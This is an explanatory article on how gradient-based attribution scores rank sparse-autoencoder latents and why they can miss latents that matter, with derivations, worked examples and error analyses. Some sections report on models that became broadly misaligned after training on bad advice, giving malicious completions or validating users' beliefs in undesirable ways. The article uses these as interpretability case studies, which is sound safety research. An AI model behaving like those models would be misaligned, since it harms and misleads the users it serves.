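# Why gradient-based attribution can miss the dictionary latents behind a behaviour

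## Sparse dictionaries and attribution scores

Attribution means estimating how much each part of a neural network contributes to an output. The parts can be input words or single neurons, but in recent work on language models they are often the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers who want to find the latents behind a behaviour, such as flattering the user, can seldom test each one, because a dictionary may hold millions. Instead, they usually compute an attribution score for each latent, which uses gradients (the rates at which the output responds to small changes inside the model) to estimate how much the behaviour would change without that latent. They then rank all the latents by score and examine the highest-ranked ones.

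A search guided by attribution scores can find nothing even though the dictionary contains a latent that matters, because that latent got a low score and nobody looked at it. The likelihood of such a false negative in a given case depends on how the score works.

### The dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation vector, written x below. The individual numbers in x rarely have a meaning a person could name.

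An SAE offers units that more often do. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write its decomposition as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, a vector of length one. The latent's activation fᵢ(x), which is never negative, measures how strongly the latent is present at this token. The vector b is a constant, and the reconstruction error ε(x) is whatever part of x the other terms leave out, so the equation always holds exactly. The dictionary is called sparse because almost all the fᵢ are zero on any one token.

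Dictionaries are much wider than the vectors they describe. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model, with 64 latents for every coordinate of x. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

The SAE's encoder computes the activations. It takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of x for each latent, then applies a selection rule, usually one of three. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the training objective adds a penalty on large activations so that few latents stay active. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK partly because the penalty used with ReLU pulls every positive activation towards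 zero, including those that should be large.

### The exact effect of a latent

To say that a latent matters for a behaviour, a researcher must first express the behaviour as a number, the behaviour metric m. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the model reads "The teacher" and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". When there are two candidate answers, Nanda's *Attribution Patching* recommends using the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Nanda warns against using the probability itself, because a change that restores half of a log-probability difference can barely change the probability.

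The researcher also needs a baseline, a value rᵢ to which the latent moves. Setting it to zero is zero-ablation. Setting it to the latent's average over many prompts is mean-ablation. Copying the value from a second prompt, such as "The teachers", is activation patching. The exact effect is then the change in the metric when the researcher sets the latent to its baseline and runs the model again:

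exact effect of i = m(with fᵢ set to rᵢ) − m(as it was)

With this sign convention, a latent that supports the behaviour has a negative effect, because removing it lowers m. The effect also depends on the baseline. If a latent has the same activation on "The teacher" and "The teachers", patching one value over the other changes nothing, so its exact effect is zero even if the model relies on it heavily in both sentences.

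In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write the intervention as adding (rᵢ − fᵢ) vᵢ to the activation vector x at each token where the researcher intervenes. The other latents keep their activations, the error term stays in place, and the later layers recompute everything that depends on x.

Each such measurement takes a forward pass, one run of the model from the edited layer to the output. Each latent needs its own pass, because changing two at once would mix their effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work at OpenAI with a dictionary of two million latents. Measuring every effect exactly would take two million passes for one prompt, and averaging over many prompts would multiply that number. A zero baseline reduces the number of passes,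 since removing a latent that is already at zero does nothing. But with a hundred active latents at each of a thousand tokens, up to 100,000 pairs of latent and token remain. The problem is older than SAEs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which would need its own pass.

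### Deriving the attribution score

The way round this cost is to replace the model by a straight line. Keep everything fixed except the activation of one latent, so that m becomes an ordinary function of fᵢ. Taylor's theorem expresses the change in m as a series:

m(rᵢ) − m(fᵢ) = (rᵢ − fᵢ) m′(fᵢ) + ½ (rᵢ − fᵢ)² m″(fᵢ) + …

The left side is the exact effect. The first term on the right is the attribution score, which is the distance the latent moves times the slope of the metric at the latent's current value. The remaining terms are the score's error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits this error into the quadratic term, which depends on how the slope changes, and a remainder that grows with the cube of the distance.

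What makes the score cheap is the form of the slope. Raising fᵢ slightly moves x slightly in the direction vᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope is therefore the dot product of vᵢ with g, the gradient of m with respect to x:

attribution score of i = (rᵢ − fᵢ) (vᵢ · g)

The vector g does not depend on i. A single backward pass, the same procedure that supplies gradients in training, yields g at every layer and every token. The whole computation for a pair of prompts then runs as follows:

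1. Run the model on the prompt of interest and store the activations fᵢ and the metric.
2. Run it on the second prompt and store the baselines rᵢ.
3. Run the backward pass from m on the prompt of interest and store g.
4. For each latent, take the dot product of vᵢ with g and multiply by rᵢ − fᵢ.

That is two forward passes and one backward pass. With a zero baseline, or an average computed in advance, the second forward pass is unnecessary. Step 4 covers the whole dictionary in one matrix multiplication per token, without running the model. In general, measuring the exact effects of N components takes N interventions per prompt, while estimating all N takes one backward pass (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). For a model the size of GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speedup for attention heads (the units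 that move information between tokens) at each position.

The encoder's selection rule does not affect the slope, g. A JumpReLU threshold is discontinuous and has no useful derivative at the jump, but Guo and colleagues point out that the encoder affects only the size of the edit, fᵢ, while g comes from the part of the model after x. The scores are also additive, which exact effects in general are not. A latent's score over a whole prompt is the sum of its scores at the separate tokens, and the score of a group of latents at one layer is the sum of its members' scores.

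Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a variant that leaves out the encoder and measures how far x extends along the decoder direction, relative to the average over a large set of prompts. A latent that the encoder has switched off can then still receive a score. They multiply the slope by this distance, rather than using the slope alone, because a steep slope shows only that turning the latent up could push the model towards a completion. The product is large only for a latent that is also active on the prompt, and so could have contributed to the completion the model produced.

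### Three latents worked through

Suppose that three latents, A, B and C, are active on the last token of a prompt, with activations 6, 2 and 0.5, and that the rest of the model amounts to the formula

m = 0.1 f_A + 0.7 f_B + 0.05 f_B² − 2 f_C

The metric is then 0.6 + 1.4 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. A researcher working on a real model would have only this value and the gradients from the backward pass, not the formula. The gradients are 0.1 for A, 0.7 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.9 for B, and −2 for C. The baseline is zero, so the change in each latent is minus its activation.

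| Latent | Activation | Gradient | Attribution score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| C | 0.5 | −2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| A | 6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Deleting one latent at a time from the formula gives each latent's exact effect. Without B, for instance, the metric is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, a fall of 1.6. The scores and exact effects have the same signs and the same order by size. B supports the behaviour most, C works against it, and A contributes little. Ranking by activation would have put A first, and ranking by gradient, C. The scores for A and C are exact because the metric is linear in their activations. The score for B is off by 0.2, the quadratic term of the Taylor series, ½ × 2² × 0.1.

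Gradient predictions are often about as accurate for real latents as for these three. Guo and colleagues compared the predictions with single-latent ablations in four pairs of model and SAE, built on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient prediction had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from a linear probe, a regression fitted to how activations and output vary together across prompts, had the right sign in 17 to 35 per cent. Marks and colleagues also found the attribution score accurate for most SAE latents, except in the earliest layers, where it was too small.

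### Integrated gradients

The error for B arose because the slope changes along the way from 2 to 0, and the score uses only its value at the start. Integrated gradients replace that one slope by an average over the path from the current value to the baseline. In the version that Marks and colleagues use, with N points on the path,

integrated-gradients score of i = (rᵢ − fᵢ) × (1/N) Σₖ m′(rᵢ + (k/N)(fᵢ − rᵢ)), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

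They set N to 10. For latent B, the ten points are 0, 0.2, 0.4, up to 1.8. The average slope is 0.79, which gives a score of −1.58, against an exact effect of −1.6. More points would close the remaining gap. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope over the full path times the distance equals the exact effect for a latent that moves alone.

That guarantee would be useless if each latent needed its own path, since ten gradient computations take more compute than the one forward pass that gives the exact effect. Marks and colleagues avoid this by computing the score in parallel for all latents that do not depend on one another, such as those in a single layer. These latents move to their baselines together, so the slope for one also reflects changes in the others, and the result is again an approximation. Latents in a later layer depend on those in earlier ones and need a separate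 round, so the extra compute grows with both N and the number of layers in sequence. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more, which explains why many searches on large models still use the plain score.

### From saliency maps to dictionary latents

Dupre la Tour and Mossing trace the idea to saliency maps in computer vision, which use the gradient of an image classifier's output to mark the pixels that influenced it. Unlike pixels, which have no fixed meaning from one image to the next, latents are the same across tokens and prompts, so researchers can average their scores over many examples to reduce noise. Kramár and colleagues credit papers from 2016 and 2017 with suggesting the first-order expansion for a network's internal units.

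Nanda named attribution patching and developed it at Anthropic with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. Nanda tested the approximation on GPT-2 Small and found it good for small pieces of the computation, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for large ones, such as the entire residual stream at a token. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to the connections between components. Individual scores in that paper fitted the exact effects rather poorly (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the method did well at recovering circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. Marks and colleagues then extended attribution patching to SAE latents and the error terms, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing used it to look for latents behind misaligned completions.

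Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, with exact patching of the top-scoring components as the next step. Kramár and colleagues call this next step verification. They go down the ranking and measure the exact effect of each component in turn. This removes components whose scores are too high, but researchers normally stop long before reaching a component whose score is far too low.

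## From a low score to the claim that a latent is absent

Attribution scores are good at picking out latents whose removal changes a model's output. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents with a statistical method based only on how activations and outputs vary together across prompts. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times larger. The gradient predicted both results closely.

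They picked this example after the main analysis, but their aggregate results are consistent with it. For each task, they selected up to ten latents on one set of prompts and ablated them together on another. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients for every combination of model and task. Attribution did better than the statistical method from the Turkish example in three of the four models.

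Guo and colleagues also compared the methods on steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation vector. Among latents that the statistical method had already selected, attribution ranked the one with the strongest steering effect first in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for the statistical method. Attribution still ranked a weaker latent first in 12 cases.

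*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) makes a similar comparison. At comparable steering strengths, latents chosen by gradient attribution generally moved the metric much further than latents chosen for their correlation with a concept. Part of that advantage comes from the design, because the metric was a probe's output and attribution selected latents for their effect on that output.

### An early search in GPT-2

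Gao and colleagues described a search of this kind in 2024. Their dictionary for GPT-2 had 131,072 latents, of which 32 were active on any one token. They wrote a prompt by hand and chose a set of "positive" tokens that would express the behaviour and a set of "negative" tokens that would not. The behaviour metric was the difference between the logits of the two sets. They sorted the latents by activation times gradient and inspected them in that order. This product is the negative of the attribution score for a zero baseline, so a latent that supports the positive tokens has a positive value.

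The search quickly found latents for profanity and child sexual content, among others. When Gao and colleagues held the profanity latent at a negative value, GPT-2 produced significantly less profanity, though it still copied some from the prompt. They describe the result informally and give no figures for the drop. The example shows that a search can succeed with one prompt and one backward pass when the behaviour depends on a choice between a few known tokens.

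### OpenAI's search for latents behind misaligned completions

In December 2025, Dupré la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to behaviour that spreads over whole completions. Earlier that year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had studied models that give malicious answers on many topics after training on bad advice in a single area (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They compared each latent's activation before and after that training, then steered with the latents that had changed most. The comparison requires two closely related models, while attribution needs only the misbehaving one. A large change in a latent's activation also doesn't show that the latent causes anything.

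The search starts from pairs of completions that the model itself has produced from the same prompt. One completion, C, shows the behaviour and the other, C′, does not. The metric is the model's loss on a completion, which is the negative of its log-probability. For each latent i, the score for completion C is

sᵢ(C) = average over prompt tokens of −(vᵢ · g_C) (vᵢ · (x − x̄))

This is their encoder-free variant of the attribution score. Here g_C is the gradient of the loss on C, and the baseline is the average activation vector x̄. Because the metric is a loss, a positive score means the latent made the completion more likely.

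Dupre la Tour and Mossing then subtract sᵢ(C′) from sᵢ(C) and average the difference over all the pairs. The model processes text from left to right, so the activation vectors at the prompt tokens are the same for both completions and only the gradients differ. A latent that raises the log-probability of both completions equally gets a difference of zero, so the ranking leaves it out and favours latents that separate bad completions from good ones.

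The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after OpenAI trained it to give inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and kept the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. To see what these latents promote, they looked up the vocabulary tokens whose output vectors lie closest to each latent's decoder direction, a technique called the logit lens. The closest tokens included "outrage" for the first latent, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth.

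The researchers used steering as a separate test of whether the latents cause misbehaviour. They subtracted each latent's direction in the misaligned model to see whether misbehaviour fell, and added it in a separate, aligned model to see whether misbehaviour rose. GPT-5 graded the completions. Many of the 100 latents changed the rate of misalignment by more than random latents typically do.

The researchers also steered with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned and aligned models. Fewer of these had an effect, and the average change was smaller. They found the same result in the second case study, which used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way.

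One latent came first in both rankings. Steering with it also increased both behaviours the most, misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature, after the inflammatory completions it produced.

These results show that many latents near the top of the ranking matter. In each case study, the researchers steered with at most 200 of about two million latents (the two lists of 100), so the results do not show how many of the latents that matter are near the top. A claim that no relevant latent exists depends on knowing this.

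### Four meanings of "absent"

Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false statement, and a researcher wants to know whether a latent for "this statement is false" plays a part. The researcher runs an attribution search on the agreement, inspects the top 100 latents and finds nothing about falsehood. The conclusion that the latent is "absent" could then be any of four claims:

| Claim | Meaning in the example | Direct evidence |
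|---|---|---|
| Not in the dictionary | No latent stands for falsehood | Check every latent against statements labelled true or false |
| Not active on the prompts | A latent for falsehood exists, but its activation is zero here | Read its activation on these prompts |
| Not represented by the model | The activation vectors do not distinguish false statements from true ones | Train a classifier on the vectors |
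| Not used for the behaviour | The vectors carry the distinction, but it does not affect the agreement | Change the vectors along that distinction and run the model again |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model may represent falsehood even though the dictionary has no latent for it, because several latents together, or the reconstruction error, carry the information. A dictionary may contain a suitable latent that is inactive on the chosen prompts. The model may also represent falsehood on those prompts but agree with the user for an unrelated reason.

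An attribution score estimates an effect, so an attribution search gives the most direct evidence about whether the model uses a concept for the behaviour. Even then, the score covers only the effect of changing one latent at a time. The search gives much less evidence about whether the model represents the concept or whether the dictionary contains a latent for it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has information that its answers do not reflect needs to answer those last two questions.

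### The argument from a null result

The step from a null result to "not in the dictionary" is an argument by contradiction. Suppose that the dictionary does contain a latent L for the concept. The argument then needs six premises:

1. L's attribution score is close to its exact effect. Large changes can break this premise (*When a gradient misjudges the effect of a large change*), and so can flat regions of the metric (*Saturation: gradients in flat regions*).
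2. L has an effect of its own, so that moving L alone changes the metric (*Cancelling paths and effects shared among latents*).
3. L is active on the prompts (*Latents that are inactive or just below the selection cutoff*).
4. The concept affects the output through the latents and not through the reconstruction error (*When the reconstruction error carries the effect*).
5. The model uses the concept to produce the behaviour on these prompts (*Concepts that are represented but not used on the chosen prompts*).
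6. The researcher reads far enough down the ranking to reach L, and recognises it.

Premises 2 to 5 are meant to ensure that L's exact effect is large. Premise 1 then implies that L has a large score, and premise 6 implies that the researcher would discover L. Since the researcher discovered nothing, the dictionary does not contain L.

The reasoning is sound if all six premises hold, but one false premise is enough for the search to miss L even though L is in the dictionary. Moderate doubts about each premise also add up. If each has a 90 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, so the search would miss L almost half the time. The 90 per cent figure is only illustrative, and the real one will vary between premises and searches.

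The argument can fail in ways that leave the latent "absent" in another sense. If premise 3 is false, "absent" means only that the latent was not active on the prompts. If premise 5 is false, it means only that the model did not use the concept for this behaviour.

To conclude that the model does not represent the concept, a researcher must also assume that the dictionary has a latent for every concept in the model. Gao and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption, since they point out that language models learn many concepts, so a dictionary has to be very large to recover all the relevant ones.

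### How far down the list

Premise 6 concerns the researcher's procedure, and it can fail even when every score is exact. A list of 100 latents from a dictionary of two million covers 0.005 per cent of the dictionary. Researchers stop there because testing even one latent by steering requires generating completions for a whole set of prompts and having a grader read them all.

Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their activations rose after training on bad advice, then steered GPT-4o with the first 1,000, going ten times further down the ranking. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, adjusting the steering strength for each latent so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. The table lists each latent's place in the ranking and its scores under steering for misalignment overall and for one narrower behaviour, ranking résumés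 incorrectly. Without steering, GPT-4o scored zero on both.

| Place in ranking | Label | Overall misalignment (%) | Incorrect résumé ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | 57 | 0 |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | 43 | 5 |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | 38 | 20 |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 23 | 30 |
| 340 | "What not to do" | 15 | 0 |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | 9 | 0 |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | 8 | 0 |
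| 249 | Understatement | 7 | 3 |
| 269 | Scathing review | 6 | 77 |
| 573 | First-person narrative | 6 | 0 |

A cut-off at 100 would have excluded six of the ten latents. This would have mattered little for the main question, since the four remaining latents are also the four with the strongest effects on overall misalignment. But one of the six, the "scathing review" latent in place 269, had by far the largest effect of the ten on résumé ranking. A researcher who stopped at 100 could have wrongly concluded that no latent in this dictionary strongly affects résumé ranking. A ranking made from résumé prompts might have put that latent higher, so it is safer not to apply a null result for one behaviour to another.

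Important latents ranked even lower when OpenAI looked at decreases in activation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, reports tests of the 1,000 latents whose activations fell most after the same kind of training. Steering with some of these latents made misaligned models behave well again. Of the ten with the strongest effect, only three ranked in the top 100. The other seven ranked 135th, 249th, 278th, 348th, 505th, 860th and 950th. Because two of the ten were so close to the end of the tested range, there were probably others beyond it.

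Both of these rankings used changes in activation. Judging by the comparison in the two case studies on misaligned completions, an attribution ranking should place relevant latents closer to the top. How much closer is unknown, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not steer with latents ranked below 100th.

Averaging can also push a latent down an attribution ranking. The method's final score is a mean over completion pairs. With 35 pairs, a latent that scores 7 on one pair and zero on the other 34 has a mean of 0.2, the same as a latent that scores 0.2 on every pair. Averaging reduces noise, but it also hides latents that matter a great deal in rare cases. If a behaviour has several causes, each affecting only a few prompts, all of them may fall below the cut-off.

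### Recognising the latent

A researcher who reaches the right latent still has to recognise that it is relevant. Researchers usually label a latent by having a person or a language model summarise the texts on which it is most active. For the "provocative" latent, which ranked first, GPT-5 summarised these texts as long-form political argumentation about civic policy, governance and ideological conflict. A researcher looking for the source of misaligned health advice could easily have dismissed the latent after reading that label.

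Other evidence better indicated what the latent does. The closest vocabulary tokens included "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", and GPT-5 described the steered completions as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not need a label to notice the latent, because they steered with all 100 candidates.

The mismatch arises because such a label describes the inputs that activate a latent, while the search is for latents that change the output. *From Isolation to Entanglement* cites a 2025 finding that the latents that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output. The ten latents that Wang and colleagues kept fit this pattern. Labels such as "miscellaneous fiction" and "first-person narrative" have no apparent link to malicious answers, and Wang and colleagues note that the tokens that activate these latents often have no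 obvious relation to the concept. Two of the ten latents that made misaligned models behave well again are labelled "sad news" and "formal documentation".

A latent's label can also misdescribe the inputs that activate it. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring method mostly rewarded explanations for covering the cases where the latent was active and hardly penalised them for covering cases where it was inactive. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to worsen as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

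A label can also be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to Anthropic's work on a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, discusses a latent named after the Golden Gate Bridge because the bridge appears in the texts that activate it most strongly. However, most of the latent's activations occur on text unrelated to the bridge. A researcher looking for what the latent does in those other texts would have no reason to open an entry with that name.

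Matching latents to a concept by statistics, rather than by reading, can pick out the wrong latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that a latent can correlate with an attribute it does not encode, because what it does encode tends to occur alongside that attribute. To check for this, the paper builds pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one attribute and tests whether the matched latents rise when the attribute is added and fall when it is removed. A researcher who skips this check may choose a latent for something that merely accompanies the concept, find that the latent has no effect, and wrongly conclude that the concept plays no role.

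Steering with every candidate doesn't rely on labels, but the result depends on the direction of steering and on the model. Many of the latents that OpenAI found most effective at restoring good behaviour in misaligned models had only a limited effect when researchers suppressed them in the original model. OpenAI interprets these latents as protective, meaning that losing one does little by itself but reactivating it can counteract the misalignment. A researcher who tested candidates only by suppressing them in a well-behaved model would have rejected many of them.

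## When a gradient misjudges the effect of a large change

Attribution patching relies on Nanda's assumption that the model is a locally linear function of its activations. Smooth functions are close to linear over short distances, but removing a strongly active latent can be a large change. If the slope changes a lot between the latent's original value and the baseline, the score can be far from the exact effect, and the first premise of the argument from a null result fails.

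### The error, term by term

The Taylor error derived earlier for a single latent has a general form, which Zhang and Wang give for any component whose activation vector moves by δ:

exact effect − attribution score = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the entries of the vector. It describes how the gradient changes as the vector moves. δᵀHδ is the curvature along the direction of the change, multiplied by the squared length of δ. The remainder Φ(δ) is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the path. For a latent, δ = (rᵢ − fᵢ)vᵢ, so the first term becomes ½ (rᵢ − fᵢ)² vᵢᵀHvᵢ.

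Suppose that the metric depends on a latent's activation z through the formula m = 3z − z²/2. The latent has activation 2.5 and the baseline is zero. The slope is 3 − z = 0.5, so the attribution score is −2.5 × 0.5 = −1.25. The exact effect of setting the latent to zero is m(0) − m(2.5) = −4.375, which is 3.5 times as large. The second derivative is −1 everywhere, so the quadratic term is ½ × 2.5² × (−1) = −3.125. Adding it to the score gives exactly −4.375 because the formula has no terms above the quadratic.

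The same formula gives different errors at different activations:

| Activation | Slope | Attribution score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | −1.375 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 | −3.375 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 | −4.375 |

The scores at 0.5 and 2.5 are identical, although removing the latent has more than three times the effect at 2.5. From 1.5 to 2.5, the score shrinks while the exact effect grows. At 3, the slope is zero, so the score is too. This is an extreme case that belongs with flat regions.

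The score is too small here because each extra unit of activation adds less to the metric than the one before. If each unit added more than the one before, the score would be too large, as it was for latent B in the earlier example. So diminishing returns are the main concern for false negatives.

The size of the change also matters, because the quadratic term grows with the square of the distance, while the score grows only in proportion to the distance. With the same slope and curvature, doubling the distance doubles the error as a share of the score. A zero baseline is therefore riskiest for the latents that are most active on a prompt.

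The choice of baseline affects the distance, and Zhang and Wang measured how it changes the error for attention heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4 per cent when the baseline came from a prompt with one random token replaced, and 18.3 per cent when the baseline was zero. But in Pythia-410M, on a task about names, the zero baseline gave the lower median error, at 9.4 per cent compared with 13.3 per cent for a baseline taken from another prompt.

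They also checked the cubic bound on the remainder. They estimated L₃ from three points along each path, which can miss sharper changes between those points. The bound held for 82 per cent of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The failures in GPT-2 were concentrated in layer 0, where the median estimate of L₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers. A change in the first layer passes through the whole network, so its effect can become nonlinear in more places.

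### Curvature after the component

Zhang and Wang conclude that the dominant error comes from how the later network responds, rather than from the component itself. A neuron in an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) applies a curved activation function f to its input z, and the curvature f″(z) is easy to compute. Across three model families, the curvature of the final metric as a function of z was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z), and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting scores with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than making no correction.

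Their other measurements complicate this conclusion for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35 per cent for neurons patched before the activation function f and 4 per cent for neurons patched after it. Both patches send the same value into the rest of the network, so their exact effects are identical, and the two scores differ only because the first also uses a linear approximation of f. The activation function must therefore contribute much of the error in the first case, even though f″(z) alone is a poor guide to the size of that error. This may be partly because ½f″(z)δ² leaves out how strongly the metric depends on the neuron's output.

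For an SAE latent, the conclusion holds by construction, because changing the latent's activation moves x in a straight line along vᵢ. All the error comes from what the later layers do with x, so a researcher cannot tell from the dictionary whether a latent's score is reliable. Zhang and Wang suggest that the encoder's selection rule could add curvature, but this would matter only when tracing an effect through the encoder of a later dictionary.

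The choice of metric matters less. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, patched before the activation function, the error was 33 per cent with a raw logit as the metric, 39 per cent with a logit difference and 41 per cent with a log-probability. Converting logits to probabilities adds some curvature, but most of the error was already present with the raw logit.

### A head that fell from 7th to 27th

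Zhang and Wang describe one false negative in detail. GPT-2 Small is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names. Over 50 such prompts, they measured the exact effect of each of the model's 144 attention heads and compared it with that head's attribution score.

Head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) detects repeated tokens, which helps the model identify John as the name that has already appeared twice. The head's exact effect was 0.765, which ranked 7th. Its attribution score was 0.174, less than a quarter of the exact effect, and ranked 27th. Adding the quadratic term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th. Almost half of the exact effect was still missing, so the higher-order terms also mattered.

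The top 20 heads by attribution included 19 of the 20 with the largest exact effects, all except L4H11. A researcher who inspected only that list would have had little reason to suspect a problem, and would have left out a head that earlier research had identified as part of the mechanism.

Zhang and Wang see L4H11 as an example of a wider pattern, in which attribution underestimates heads with large activations because swapping the names then causes a large change. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the largest errors occurred in layers 11 to 15, which also carry out the task. So errors can be largest among the components the researcher is looking for.

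### A score for the score's reliability

To find such cases without measuring every exact effect, Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which compares the first term that the approximation leaves out with the approximation itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |attribution score|)

An R far below 1 suggests that the attribution score is accurate, and an R near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the score. In the example with z = 2.5, R is 3.125 / 1.25 = 2.5, which exactly equals the error divided by the score. For L4H11, R is 1.32, but the true error was 3.4 times the score. R was high enough to show that the head's score was unreliable, but it understated the error because it leaves out the higher-order terms.

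They tested how well R detects unreliable components, meaning those with errors of more than 50 per cent, using 3,600 heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unreliable component has a higher R than a randomly chosen reliable one. Chance would be 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, R flagged about 1,440 components (40 per cent), of which about 520 (36 per cent) were unreliable. This was 89 per cent of all the unreliable components, and R missed the other 60 or so.

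R did much better among components with larger effects. When Zhang and Wang divided the components into quarters by the size of their exact effects, the area under the curve was above 0.97 in each of the upper three quarters for every model they tested. Grouping the components by the size of the change gave the same result. This is encouraging for false negatives, which by definition matter for the behaviour, but a researcher does not know in advance which components are in the lowest quarter.

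More seriously, R is undefined when the attribution score is zero, because R divides by that score. Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite in that case, which flags the component for correction. But with a zero baseline, every inactive latent in a dictionary has a score of zero, so this convention would flag almost the whole dictionary. A researcher would have to remove the inactive latents first.

Scores close to zero cause a similar problem. A latent with a score of 0.0001 and a quadratic term of 0.0002 has R = 2, higher than L4H11, although both numbers are negligible. Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the absolute error bounds in such cases. If a search found nothing, it makes sense to rank latents by the quadratic term or the corrected estimate, since a false negative has a small score and a large error. Neither ranking helps where the metric is so flat that its slope and curvature are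 both zero.

### Correcting the estimate

The correction adds the quadratic term to the score. For a vector of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, the Hessian H has almost 590,000 entries, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which takes two backward passes. The first computes the gradient g and keeps a record of how it was computed. The second differentiates g · δ to give Hδ, and the dot product with δ gives δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, scoring all components on one prompt took 0.8 seconds with the plain method and 2.2 seconds with the correction.

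When the change is very large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal steps, computes a new gradient and a new quadratic term at the start of each, and adds up the results. The bound on the remaining error falls as 1/K², so five steps make it 25 times smaller.

Zhang and Wang tested both versions on attention heads. The table gives the mean absolute error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the year task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a later year. In the factual task, it completes a statement of fact.

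| Model and task | Plain score | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The corrections worked well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. For names in Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, and five steps brought it only slightly below the plain score's error. Neither version helped much on the factual task. Integrated gradients with ten points per head also left an error of 63.9 per cent on Pythia-410M, even though its estimate should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Either the metric changes too sharply along the path for ten points to capture, or something other than curvature contributes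 to these errors.

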